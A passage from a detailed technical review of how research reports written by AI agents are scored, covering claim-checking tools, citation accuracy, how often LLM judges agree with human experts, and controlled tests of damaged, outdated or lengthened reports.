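Many claims are rejected only because the search found nothing useful. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55% and contradicted only 3%. For almost all the others, the results neither confirmed nor ruled out some part of the claim. VeriScore puts contradicted and unconfirmed claims into one "unsupported" category, so a true claim with no evidence lowers the score as much as a false one.

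The choice of evidence has a large effect on the score. Amatya and colleagues rechecked their biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web. Precision fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that gave long answers, including a drop from 35% to 14% for the untrained model, and the ranking of the models changed.

The gap between studies can be wider still. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on the 183 biographies from the FActScore test and reported a precision of 13.3%. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same set and reported more than 90%. GPT-4o mini is a weaker model, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 75 points. Jafari and colleagues checked claims only against the documents they had retrieved for each request, while Zhao and colleagues searched Google for any fact that Wikipedia didn't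 support. Precision scores from two studies are comparable only if both checked claims against the same evidence.

The extraction step also adds some noise. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same set of answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

### Counting some facts more than others

Precision gives every claim equal weight, so a serious mistake can barely lower the score of an answer whose other details are mostly correct. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many planets the solar system has. A long answer that says nine but gets most other details right still scores well.

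The researchers collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a model falsify the most important fact in each answer while changing as little else as possible. On open-ended questions, the average FActScore precision fell only from 83.6% to 78.8%. When the model deleted the key fact instead, precision did not change.

Wanner and colleagues then had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and scored only the vital ones. For questions with a single answer, such as the one about planets, falsifying the key fact lowered precision from 72.8% to 48.7%. For open-ended questions the drop was still small, from 82.7% to 75.4%, because long answers contain many vital claims and no obvious central one. Research reports are usually closer to answers to open-ended questions.

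A stricter version flags any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. It flagged 90% of the falsified single-answer responses, but also 45% of the unaltered ones. Some of the unaltered responses it flagged probably contained mistakes, but the check is too sensitive to show on its own that an answer is bad.

Recall can also take importance into account. Jafari and colleagues replace the number K with a list of facts that a good answer should contain:

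1. The program retrieves documents on the request, extracts their facts and merges duplicates.
2. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic.
3. The program converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and adds the two, with adjustable weights, to give the fact's importance.
4. A model decides whether the answer covers each fact. Weighted recall is the importance of the covered facts divided by the importance of all the facts.

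Suppose the list for the Northport tax has four facts. Its effect on sales has an importance of 2, its rate has an importance of 1, and two details of the council vote have 0.5 each, for a total of 4. An answer that covers the sales effect and the rate has a weighted recall of 3 / 4 = 75%, while one that covers only the two details of the vote has 25%. Without weights, both would score 50%.

This method also handles filler better than K does, because repeated or irrelevant claims can't cover additional facts on the list. In the biography test, none of the six models covered more than 11% of the facts when all facts were weighted equally. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall and cover the most important facts better than the full set. But three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact, a set of requests on 38 topics.

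Weighted recall also has weaknesses. The list can be no better than the documents behind it, and a model decides what is important. Wanner and colleagues say it is unclear where numerical weights should come from, and suggest the weights might have to depend on the type of question and what users want.

### Whether the citations support the claims

The tools above look for their own evidence and ignore any sources the text cites. FACT, the citation half of DeepResearch Bench, checks those sources. A model extracts each cited statement with its web address and removes duplicates that take the same fact from the same page. The program then downloads each page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement.

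Du and colleagues report two numbers for each agent:

- **Citation accuracy** is the share of statement–page pairs in which the page supports the statement. It is calculated for each report and then averaged, and a report with no citations scores zero.
- **Effective citations** is the average number of supported pairs per report.

The results below are from April and May 2025, so they describe older versions of these products. The last column gives RACE, the report-quality score from the same test.

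| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.44% | 111.21 | 48.88 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.96% | 40.79 | 46.98 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.24% | 31.26 | 42.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.68% | 32.48 | 40.67 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.36% | 8.35 | 40.22 |

Gemini supplied more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity Deep Research, but a larger share of its citations failed. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives an estimated 137 citations per Gemini report, of which about 25 lacked support, and about 35 per Perplexity report, of which three or four lacked support. Gemini's report would be more useful for finding sources to follow up, while Perplexity's would be safer for quoting a statement without opening the link.

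Du and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with human ones on 100 pairs. The model agreed on 96% of the pairs that people had marked as supported and on 92% of the others. Correcting for errors at those rates would raise Gemini's accuracy to about 83% and Perplexity's to about 93%, so the difference between them would remain.

The last two rows of the table show how little RACE depends on citations. The two systems' report quality scores differ by less than half a point, but one has a citation accuracy of 94% and the other 39%. This is expected because the RACE judge's input doesn't include the citations.

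Neither FACT number includes statements without a citation, so an agent can improve its accuracy by citing only its safest statements. The number of effective citations can probably rise without any new information. The program removes duplicates only within a page, so the same fact linked to three pages seems to count three times.

FACT also doesn't check whether the cited page is correct, and one experiment on report scoring deliberately falsifies facts while leaving the citations matching. The presence of a citation isn't a sign that a statement is true, either. When Min and colleagues examined biographies written by Perplexity in 2023, 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones had citations.

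### Why claim checking misses weak reasoning

Claim checkers split a text into separate claims, but its reasoning is mostly in the connections between them. Suppose a report says that a city's bus ridership rose in the year after fares fell, that a new university campus opened in the same year, and that the fare cut caused the rise. The fare cut, the campus opening and the rise in ridership may all be easy to confirm, but they don't establish that the fare cut caused the rise, because the new campus is an obvious alternative explanation.

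Song and colleagues discuss this problem using the claim that winning a 1968 championship "solidified" the martial artist Chuck Norris's reputation. Confirming the victory and the reputation separately doesn't show that the victory strengthened the reputation. A tool that breaks sentences into the smallest possible facts may lose that connection.

VeriScore tends to keep such a sentence whole, but few web pages state the exact connection, so the verdict is usually "unsupported". Song and colleagues found that the claims VeriScore supported tended to resemble encyclopedia entries, while those it rejected often needed expertise or evidence from many documents. Their study dates from 2024, and a stronger model could reason further from the same search results, but it would still judge the claims one at a time, usually from short extracts.

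VeriScore ignores advice and opinion, so a report's final recommendation has no effect on its score, even when the recommendation doesn't follow from the facts. A report that presents only one side's evidence can also have perfect precision, as long as each claim is true.

Checking claims is also harder when sources disagree. Min and colleagues assume that the texts they check against do not conflict, and say that FActScore is unsuitable for debatable claims or for sources that often contradict each other. The best part of report B is its explanation of why its sources conflict. Suppose the explanation adds three sound claims to B's 60, and the search results confirm none of them. B's precision would fall from 95% to 57 / 63, or about 90%, roughly the same as C's, and deleting the explanation would bring it back to 95%.

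## How far automatic scores agree with human experts

Researchers can often check a factual claim against a web page, but they have no such reference for judging whether one report is deeper or better organised than another. They therefore test automatic scores for these qualities by checking whether the higher-scoring report is the one human experts prefer.

Developers usually check their own scoring rules against human judgments. WritingBench's critic, a small judge model that scores answers on five criteria, matched human markers' preferences in 83% of pairs. RACE, the report-quality score in DeepResearch Bench, matched the experts' preferences in 71.3% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%.

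A program can match experts more often than they match each other when individual judgments are noisy. Suppose experts as a group lean one way on each pair of reports, and each expert independently follows the group's view 80% of the time. Two experts then agree when both follow it (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both depart from it (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68% of pairs. A judge that always picked the group's choice would match each expert on 80% of pairs. Agreement between experts is therefore a useful benchmark for automatic scores, but not an upper limit.

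Huang and colleagues checked a narrower kind of decision. In DRBench Pro, a judge decides whether a report covers each link between two related subjects. Its verdicts matched human labels with a macro-F1 of 0.893, an average of the F1 scores for the different verdicts that counts rare verdicts as much as common ones. Deciding whether a report covers the link between remote work and office leases takes much less judgment than choosing the better of two reports. Agreement on single links also doesn't show that the depth score built from them matches expert judgments of depth.

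Other developers report lower agreement than WritingBench's do. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) collected agreement figures from tests of research answers, which range from 50% for OpenScholar to 75% for ResearchQA. Experts agreed with each other on 68% of pairs in OpenScholar and 84% in ResearchQA.

### Correlations between averages

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect, between RACE's average score for each agent and the experts' average mark. A bare prompt asking a model to score the reports reached 98.9, so RACE's correlation is less impressive than it looks beside the 71.3%.

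Both correlations are calculated from the average scores of only four agents. Averaging dozens of reports per agent cancels most of the errors on single reports. Suppose experts give four agents average marks of 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a judge gives them 71, 72, 73 and 74. The correlation is 100, the maximum, even if the judge chose the wrong report in nearly half of the individual pairs.

The difference between judging with a bare prompt and judging with a rubric is much clearer when agreement is measured on pairs of individual reports. Chen and colleagues gave eight AI judges the reports that Du and colleagues had released with experts' marks. On average, the judges agreed with the experts on 55% of pairs with a bare prompt and 71% with a rubric.

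One unusual system can also change a correlation calculated from only a few system averages. Hwang and colleagues compared expert rankings of six systems with the systems' scores on ScholarQA-CS2, a test of cited answers to computer science questions. Kendall's τ was 0.40 for all six systems and 0.70 without Elicit, a research assistant that ranked second on the test and fifth with the experts. The researchers had converted all answers to a common format, which may have hurt Elicit's presentation. For single answers, τ was only 0.25.

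### Judging outputs of 9,000 tokens

Most tests of model judges use short texts. Chen and colleagues list seven, with average outputs of between 94 and 446 tokens. Their own test, LongJudgeBench, has an average output of about 9,250 tokens. It includes research reports, surveys of computer science, creative writing, systematic reviews of medical studies, and long chains of reasoning that end in a checkable answer. Experts or trained annotators had already marked, compared or ranked the outputs.

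The researchers measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the judge's preference matched the experts'. A tie counts as correct only if the experts also had a tie. If the experts prefer one report and the judge scores both the same, the judge gets no credit, whereas picking one at random would be right half the time on average. Refusals and inputs too long for the model also count as wrong. An accuracy below 0.5 can therefore come from ties and failures as well as from bad choices.

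The table gives the average accuracy of the eight judges. These are seven models, one of which counts as two judges because it was run both with and without extended reasoning.

| What the judge assessed | Prompt only | With a rubric | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from DeepResearch Bench | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Newly collected research reports | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Surveys, structure | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
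| Surveys, content | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Systematic reviews, insight | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Creative writing | 0.58 | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a final answer is correct | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Over the whole test, references raised average accuracy from 0.533 to 0.587. Most of that gain came from checking final answers, where the reference is the right answer. On the first five rows, which cover reports, surveys and reviews, references added about two points on average and rubrics added about three.

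Rubrics helped most on the DeepResearch Bench reports. Three experts had scored those reports on four named dimensions, so the rubric probably gave the judge the experts' criteria. When the judge assessed the content of surveys, a rubric lowered its accuracy by nine points. Giving the judge both a rubric and a reference worked slightly worse overall than giving it only a reference.

The results for insight are the most relevant to analytical depth. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology made 90 comparisons between pairs of reports on 30 clinical topics. The judges' accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across the 32 combinations of judge and setting. A judge whose preferences were unrelated to the students' would usually score between about 0.40 and 0.60 on 90 comparisons, so there is no clear sign that any judge recognised insight as the students did. GPT-4o mini, the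 oldest model in the test, had the highest accuracy.

Some judges were also inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of two reviews, GPT-5.2 chose the same position again in 55.6% of pairs, and so reversed its own verdict. In each of those pairs one verdict was right and the other wrong, which pulls the judge's accuracy towards 0.5.

An impression of thoroughness could also mislead a judge. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. A report of about 12,000 tokens covered software syntax and general background at length but gave orientation only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 and the human markers 5.87.

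The judges' accuracy fell as texts grew longer for the new research reports, the surveys and the final-answer checks, but not for creative writing. The source of the creative writing had removed answers with mistakes and matched the rest for length, so the judges could compare only style, creativity and emotional effect. That may be why their accuracy there was only 58%, while WritingBench's critic reached 83% on ordinary pairs.

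### Ranking reports of similar length

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 judges on groups of research reports whose lengths, not counting web addresses, differed by no more than 10%. This was meant to stop a judge from scoring well just by preferring longer texts. The matching may have been incomplete, because one of the paper's examples pairs a 6.2-kilobyte report with a 27-kilobyte one.

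Seven general-purpose models chose the labelled winner in 75% to 92% of the 160 pairs, while nine reward models did so in 39% to 68%. When the general-purpose models had to put four reports in the labelled order, their success rate fell to between 21% and 61%.

Part of that drop occurs because ranking four reports in the exact order requires getting all six pairs right. A judge that was right on 85% of pairs would do this only 38% of the time if its errors were independent, and random ordering would succeed about 4% of the time. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 33 groups of four, so 21% and 61% represent 7 and 20 groups.

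In the same study, the models' accuracy on pairs was about 25 points lower on average when they scored each report alone than when they compared the reports directly. Scoring alone, they gave most reports 80 or 85, which produced many ties, and this test counts ties as errors. Breaking the ties at random would close some of the gap, as it did for the short replies in *PersEvalBench*.

The way the labels were made limits what the high accuracy on pairs can show. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, first scored the reports using the original tests' criteria. Three annotators who had PhDs or were doctoral students then ranked each group. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The researchers discarded groups on which the annotators could not agree or on which their ranking completely contradicted the models'. This removes many of the cases where people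 and models disagree, which tends to raise the measured accuracy of model judges. GPT-4.1, which had the highest accuracy on pairs, had also helped to score some of the reports at an early stage.

To see why judges failed, the researchers examined 52 wrong verdicts by three models, drawn from 20 hard cases:

| Type of error | Wrong verdicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on features outside the rubric | 33 | Rewarded recent citations when the rubric asked why one training method beats another |
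| Lacked knowledge | 4 | Called a real Chinese box-office record fabricated after misreading the unit *yi* (100 million) as a billion |
| Overlooked missing or invented sources | 4 | Praised specific figures while noting that their citations might not be real |
| Mistook length or layout for quality | 4 | Preferred a report with diagrams and code to one citing the official specification |
| Other | 7 | Gave a verdict without any reasoning |

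The judges never saw the rubric, so counting their verdicts in the largest category as errors assumes that the rubric's priorities were right. In the training-method case, the rubric gave the labelled winner 55.6 points out of 100 and the loser 33.3. The winner relied on a few sources cited repeatedly, while the loser had 32 different references and experimental results. All three judges preferred the loser, and a reader who cared about evidence might have done the same.

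### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues studied whether it matters how well an expert knows the topic. Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, ranked three answers to each question, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each question. On 200 randomly assigned questions, ScholarQA-CS2's overall score agreed with an expert's preference on 51.6% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 55.0%.

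Ties explain some of these low figures, because the researchers counted a disagreement whenever one expert declared a tie and the other did not. They report that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. But half credit on all the remaining 45% of pairs would raise agreement only to 77.5%, so the higher figure must come from a more generous count.

In two further experiments, the researchers controlled how well the human judges knew the topic. Near-experts picked questions from the existing test that fell within or close to their field, and the score matched their preferences on 39 of 60 pairs (65.0%). Deep experts wrote their own questions on topics they knew very well, and the score matched their preferences on 43 of 75 pairs (57.3%). The researchers conclude that a model judge is a better substitute for a general researcher than for a specialist.

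Samples this small could produce an eight-point gap by chance, but other evidence also suggests that deep experts agree with the judge less than near-experts do. Experts reviewed 151 passages on whose relevance they and the judge had disagreed. Near-experts often came to accept the judge's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion, and this contrast was statistically significant. The deep-expert experiment also replaced Elicit with another product. Elicit had caused much of the earlier disagreement, so dropping it should have raised the deep experts' agreement, but it was still lower.

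Agreement improved on several measures when experts marked the same quality as the judge. The judge's marks for coverage of the necessary content matched near-experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but matched their own coverage marks on 58.3%. An overall preference combines several qualities, and the experts weighed them differently. One expert's preferences followed that expert's marks for relevance and coverage, while another cared much more about citations.

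When 15 researchers checked the same 80 claims as the automatic judge, they agreed with it on 69% of decisions about whether a claim was fully supported. The judge was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of the disagreements.

### Judges that agree with one another

Checking one model judge against another can miss faults that both share. Wang and colleagues found that two model judges of financial reports agreed with each other more closely than either did with a human marker. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers, matched them to topics they knew, and collected about 3,000 comparisons of literature reviews. Some reviews were by people and some by AI systems, and the experts could not see which were which.

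The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B. It agreed with the experts about which draft would be a more useful starting point on 60.6% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 86.1%. A judge received half credit whenever the experts called the drafts equally good or equally bad. Qwen3-235B and a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other on 74.7%.

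The judge and the experts disagreed mostly about human writing. Experts ranked human drafts first of ten entries for overall usefulness, while the judge ranked them eighth. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between the two rankings and suggest that the judge mistook model-like fluency for quality. In the published ratings, however, the judge's order of the nine AI systems differs from the experts' by only two swaps of neighbours, which gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.97. The judge could therefore have ranked AI systems soundly while badly misjudging how they compare with a human author.

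The pattern reverses on research suggestions, where the judge agreed with experts on 62.0% of comparisons and experts agreed with each other on 55.6%. Zhao and colleagues write that experts agree more consistently than judges do on paper structure and research suggestions, but their table does not support this for suggestions.

Showing the automatic judge examples of expert verdicts improved its agreement with experts. The LitJudge tool finds earlier comparisons with a similar topic or structure and adds them to the judge's instructions, along with research gaps taken from human drafts. This raised the correlation with experts on overall usefulness from 0.467 to 0.792, while randomly chosen examples raised it to 0.634. The examples and the test cases came from the same set of 500 comparisons, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar material.

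Hwang and colleagues also tried six judges from three companies. The judges' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, but each judge agreed with experts on only 51% to 57% of pairs.

### Judges that match experts

Two other studies from 2026 found that AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 short research ideas on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', and those of the weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.43. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts' level of agreement only on soundness (whether the argument holds), and the experts also agreed least on this quality.

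GPT-6 Astra both generated and scored the ideas, so the result might not hold for ideas from other sources. The texts were also much shorter than research reports.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, used GPT-5.5 to compare reports from an automated system that refines research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. To check its judgments, they recruited online 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Five people assessed each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual people on 68% of their choices, while the people agreed with one another on 58%.

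With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement with experts runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the 58% rate at which experts agree with each other. By the simple calculation from earlier, that rate implies that each expert follows the group's view about 70% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of that view would match individual experts only about 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 seems to have come close to that level, and it matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

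By contrast, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found weak agreement when it asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*), and two scored near chance and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, scores between about 40% and 60% are hard to distinguish from chance, so even the original 60% is weak evidence of skill.

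### What separates the cases

The studies look less contradictory when agreement between judges and experts stands beside agreement among the experts themselves.

| Study | What the judge compared | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Research reports | 71% | 68% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Reports on automated experiments | 68% | 58% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Research suggestions in literature reviews | 62% | 56% |
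| Zhao and colleagues | Overall usefulness of literature reviews | 61% | 86% |
| Baig, Joren and Benton | Safety proposals | 60% | 77% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Answers to computer science questions | 52% | 55% |

The judges' figures lie within 19 points of each other, while the experts' figures span 31. Whether a judge appears as good as an expert therefore depends heavily on how much the experts agree with each other. A moderately accurate judge will match experts who often disagree but fall well short of experts who largely agree. The studies treat ties differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

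Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Hwang and colleagues found that their score agreed with experts on 43.4% of pairs when the two systems were of similar quality, and on 83.7% when they compared the best and worst of their six systems. The answers and the judge were the same throughout. A developer who validates a score on very different systems will therefore report high agreement, but the score may still fail to separate the two leading agents on a leaderboard.

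Automatic judges agreed most with human experts when they had a right answer or a single link to look for. They agreed no better than chance on insight in systematic reviews, where they had no fixed answer and probably lacked the necessary medical knowledge. When expert criteria spell out the conclusions a report must reach, agreement shows only that the judge can find those conclusions.

The effect of expertise is harder to separate from the other factors. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts judged literature reviews on topics matched to their fields and agreed on 86% of choices about overall usefulness. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts ranked computer science answers and agreed on 55%, even though most were specialists in the field. However, the first study included human drafts that were often clearly better, while the second compared AI systems, some of which were close in quality.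 The difference in agreement may come mostly from the pairs the experts saw.

Stronger models are often better judges. On literature reviews, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached correlations of 0.77 and 0.81 with the experts' rankings without any examples, compared with 0.47 for Qwen3-235B. In *InsightPro*, stronger judges agreed more with experts. In LongJudgeBench, however, GPT-5.2 did worse than several weaker models, and extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 0.576 to 0.525.

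The *TASTE* results are the hardest to explain by the strength of the judge model alone. GPT-6 Astra matched experts on short research ideas, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance on safety proposals. The two studies differ in subject, scoring and expert agreement, so a developer who wants to use a judge on a new kind of report needs to test it against experts on that kind of report.

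## Experiments that damage or lengthen a report

Experts often disagree about which of two reports is better, so a controlled edit is a clearer check on a scoring rule than their opinions are. A researcher changes only one property of a report and scores both versions. Removing the section on costs makes the report worse, so its score should fall. Ten extra paragraphs on an unrelated subject don't improve it, so they should not raise the score.

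A change in score needs a baseline, because a judge can give the same text different scores on different occasions. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for auditing judges, separates three rates: how often a verdict changes when the judge rereads an unchanged text, how often it changes after an edit that keeps the meaning, and how often it changes in the right direction after real damage. For example, a 3-point drop after someone deletes a section is meaningful if repeat scores of the unchanged report differ by half a point, but means very little if they differ by 3 points.

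The edit also has to do what the researcher intended. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark of judges for research agents, people compared the original and edited texts side by side and labelled each edit valid, invalid or ambiguous. The edits included inventing evidence, leaving evidence out and making the writing worse.

### An evaluator that searches

Ben Avraham and colleagues ran three damage tests to compare their evaluator, DREAM, with the two scores in DeepResearch Bench. RACE marks a report against a reference report, and FACT checks whether cited pages support the statements that cite them. The researchers argue that a judge that can't look things up can't tell whether a report is false or out of date, so they gave DREAM the same kind of search tools that research agents have.

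Before any marking, an agent researches the request and writes two sets of criteria. For the coverage score, it turns each essential fact into a yes-or-no question, and the score is the share that the report satisfies. For the reasoning score, it writes open questions and plans how to check each one, including what to extract from the report, what to look up, and how to compare the two. Another agent carries out the plan, starting from 10 and taking off points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

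The factuality score works claim by claim:

1. A model picks the 30 factual claims that matter most to the request.
2. For each claim, it writes search queries that leave out the claim's own answer. To check that inflation dropped to 2%, it searches for the current inflation rate, which makes it less likely to find only pages that repeat the figure.
3. It goes through the results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it.
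4. It labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

DREAM gives half a point for a partially supported claim and leaves unverifiable claims out of the calculation. If 12 claims are supported, 4 partially supported, 4 contradicted and 10 unverifiable, the score is (12 + 2) / 20 = 70%. VeriScore counts every claim without full support as a failure, which would give 12 / 30 = 40%. DREAM's rule is fairer when claims are true but obscure, but a report could also avoid losing points by making claims that nobody can check.

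Annotators rated the criteria higher when the agent could search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coverage questions averaged 0.92 with search and 0.83 without, and the reasoning questions averaged 0.93 with search and 0.84 without. The ratings cover relevance, clarity and whether someone could verify the answer, but not whether DREAM's scores match experts' choices between reports.

### Out-of-date reports

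The test of stale information used 20 requests about fast-changing subjects, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. The same research agent wrote three reports for each request. One drew on information up to December 2025, another could use only search results from before January 2025, and the third only those from before January 2024.

| Average score | Current | Cut-off January 2025 | Cut-off January 2024 |
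|---|---|---|---|
| RACE comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| RACE insight | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| DREAM coverage | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |

For reports about a year out of date, RACE's comprehensiveness score rose on ten requests and fell on the other ten. In the oddest case, a request about the US strategic Bitcoin reserve, RACE's score rose from 48.3 to 79.2 and then 82.5 as the information got older, while DREAM's coverage score fell from 81.3 to 33.0 and then 11.4.

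The criteria explain most of the difference. One RACE criterion for the TikTok report is whether it gives the deadline for selling the US business and explains possible extensions. A report that gives only the original deadline of January 2025 can satisfy it. One of DREAM's questions is whether the report gives the deadline as 23 January 2026, which a report with an earlier cut-off could hardly do.

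The result is less surprising than the table suggests, because DREAM's agent wrote its questions from current sources, and reports without access to those sources were bound to lose marks. The test shows that DREAM penalises old information and that RACE mostly doesn't. This difference matters for requests about current events, and much less for a request about the causes of the First World War. Each version of a report was also written in a separate run, so the versions probably differed in more than their dates. On two requests, DREAM's coverage score was higher for the year-old report than for the current one.

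### Bad arguments and well-cited falsehoods

For the reasoning test, Ben Avraham and colleagues produced a sound and a flawed report on each of ten requests from the same source material. The flawed reports read fluently but contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and selective evidence. DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower for the flawed reports on average, and RACE's was about 9% lower. RACE gave several flawed reports higher scores than their sound versions.

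Those percentages exaggerate the gap, because RACE divides a report's marks by the combined marks of the report and the reference. If a sound report scored 50 and its flawed version scored 45.5, the judge's marks would have fallen by about 17% relative to the reference, not 9%. That is still well short of 40%. The reversals are stronger evidence against RACE, because a compressed scale can shrink a difference but can't reverse it.

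The test also suited DREAM because its scoring instructions deduct points for unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence, which are close to the flaws the researchers inserted. In describing the test, the researchers don't mention having people check that each flaw was present and that nothing else had changed.

The test of false claims used 15 pairs of statements. Each pair had one true statement and one false one, and both cited pages that supported them. In one pair, the false statement was that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles, and the true one was that modern cars on synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between changes. The researchers replaced a growing share of the true statements with false ones. FACT stayed at about 100% throughout, while DREAM's factuality score fell almost in step with the share of true statements.

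FACT's result was inevitable because the researchers chose pages that supported the false statements. The experiment clearly shows what FACT leaves out, but not how often research agents cite misleading pages.

DREAM's result is more informative, though the test was easy. Several of the false statements are famous myths, such as that the Moon landings were staged, that people use only 10% of their brains and that the Earth is flat. A good model could probably reject these without searching. A few others are hedged or open to argument, including one that warming may turn out less catastrophic than climate models predict. The researchers also fed the statements directly into the scoring step, so the test didn't require finding claims in a long report.

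### The makers' stake and the cost of searching

The Amazon Web Services team that built DREAM ran all three tests. It chose faults that it had already argued its rivals could not detect, produced the damaged material itself, and used samples of 20, 10 and 15. The direction of the results is believable because the mechanism is clear in each case, but the sizes of the gaps are much less certain. The team still used RACE's readability rankings as a stand-in for human preferences when checking DREAM's writing-quality score, and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.6.

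*Super Research* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a plain model judge, although its authors were promoting their own metric. They removed one to three key facts from 120 reports, or added one to three relevant ones, and counted how often a score moved in the right direction. The plain judge's score did so in 14.8% to 22.2% of cases, and their metric, which is based on a graph of the subject, did so in 57.4% to 79.6%. Random movements would be right about half the time, so the judge's score probably stayed the same in most cases. A mark out of ten for a whole report may be too coarse to reflect one missing fact.

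Wang and colleagues tested their own rubric by deleting passages from reports, but did not compare it with a rival metric. The rubric groups its checkpoints under analytical questions, such as what gives a company an advantage over its competitors. They deleted every passage that answered one question and scored the whole report again. Across 27 targeted questions, the average score for the question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions that had lost no text changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges rescored an unedited report. However, the score for the targeted question did not fall in seven cases with one judge and five with the other.

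Searching could fix some of the weaknesses of a plain judge, but it adds new errors. DREAM runs several queries for each of up to 30 claims, then searches again to check the reasoning. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that this is slower and more expensive than ordinary judging, and that it depends on outside services and on what the search returns. If most of the pages found repeat a myth, the evaluator could mark a correct statement as contradicted. The neutral queries and the separate pass for opposing evidence reduce this risk but don't remove it.

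Scores may also change over time. If the agent researches a request again six months later, it will probably write different questions, and the same report could lose marks. Testers can avoid this by saving one set of questions and using it for every system they compare, but the questions then go out of date, like any other fixed rubric.

### Longer summaries win

The evidence on adding length looks contradictory at first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner, even though the average difference was only 13 or 14 words.

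The researchers then asked for summaries a tenth as long as the article. The share of first drafts within 10% of that target ranged from 60% for GPT-OSS-120b to 7% for GLM-4.5-Air, so a program counted the words and sent each draft back until it fitted. This reduced the average difference between paired summaries to about one word, but the longer summary still won about 57% of pairs. One word can hardly sway a judge, so the remaining advantage probably comes from something else, such as which model wrote the summary.

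The fall from 74% to 57% is good evidence that length, or something that comes with it, influenced the judges, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. Fourteen extra words can hold another fact, which cutting the summaries to size would have removed. People might also have preferred the longer summaries, but Zarei and colleagues had no human preferences to compare with.

When the summaries were equal in length and the judges had to pick a winner, swapping their order changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Without a difference in length, the judges often chose by position instead. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and asking the judge to think through each criterion cut disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

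### Longer reports do not

For research reports, by contrast, *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between word count and the average score for report quality (Pearson's correlation was −0.02 and Spearman's was 0.10). The study scored 800 reports, written by 16 systems on 50 expert-level tasks.

Their judge marks each report from 1 to 10 on a fixed list of 101 items, such as whether the introduction states the topic, the problem and its significance. For each task, the judge also receives an expert's list of what a good report must contain. A report that misses those requirements cannot get a high mark, whatever its other strengths. On 45 reports, this method matched experts' preferences on 84% of pairs on average across five judge models, compared with 68% for a plain prompt. The scores are therefore informative about quality, and noise alone does not explain why they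 show no link with length.

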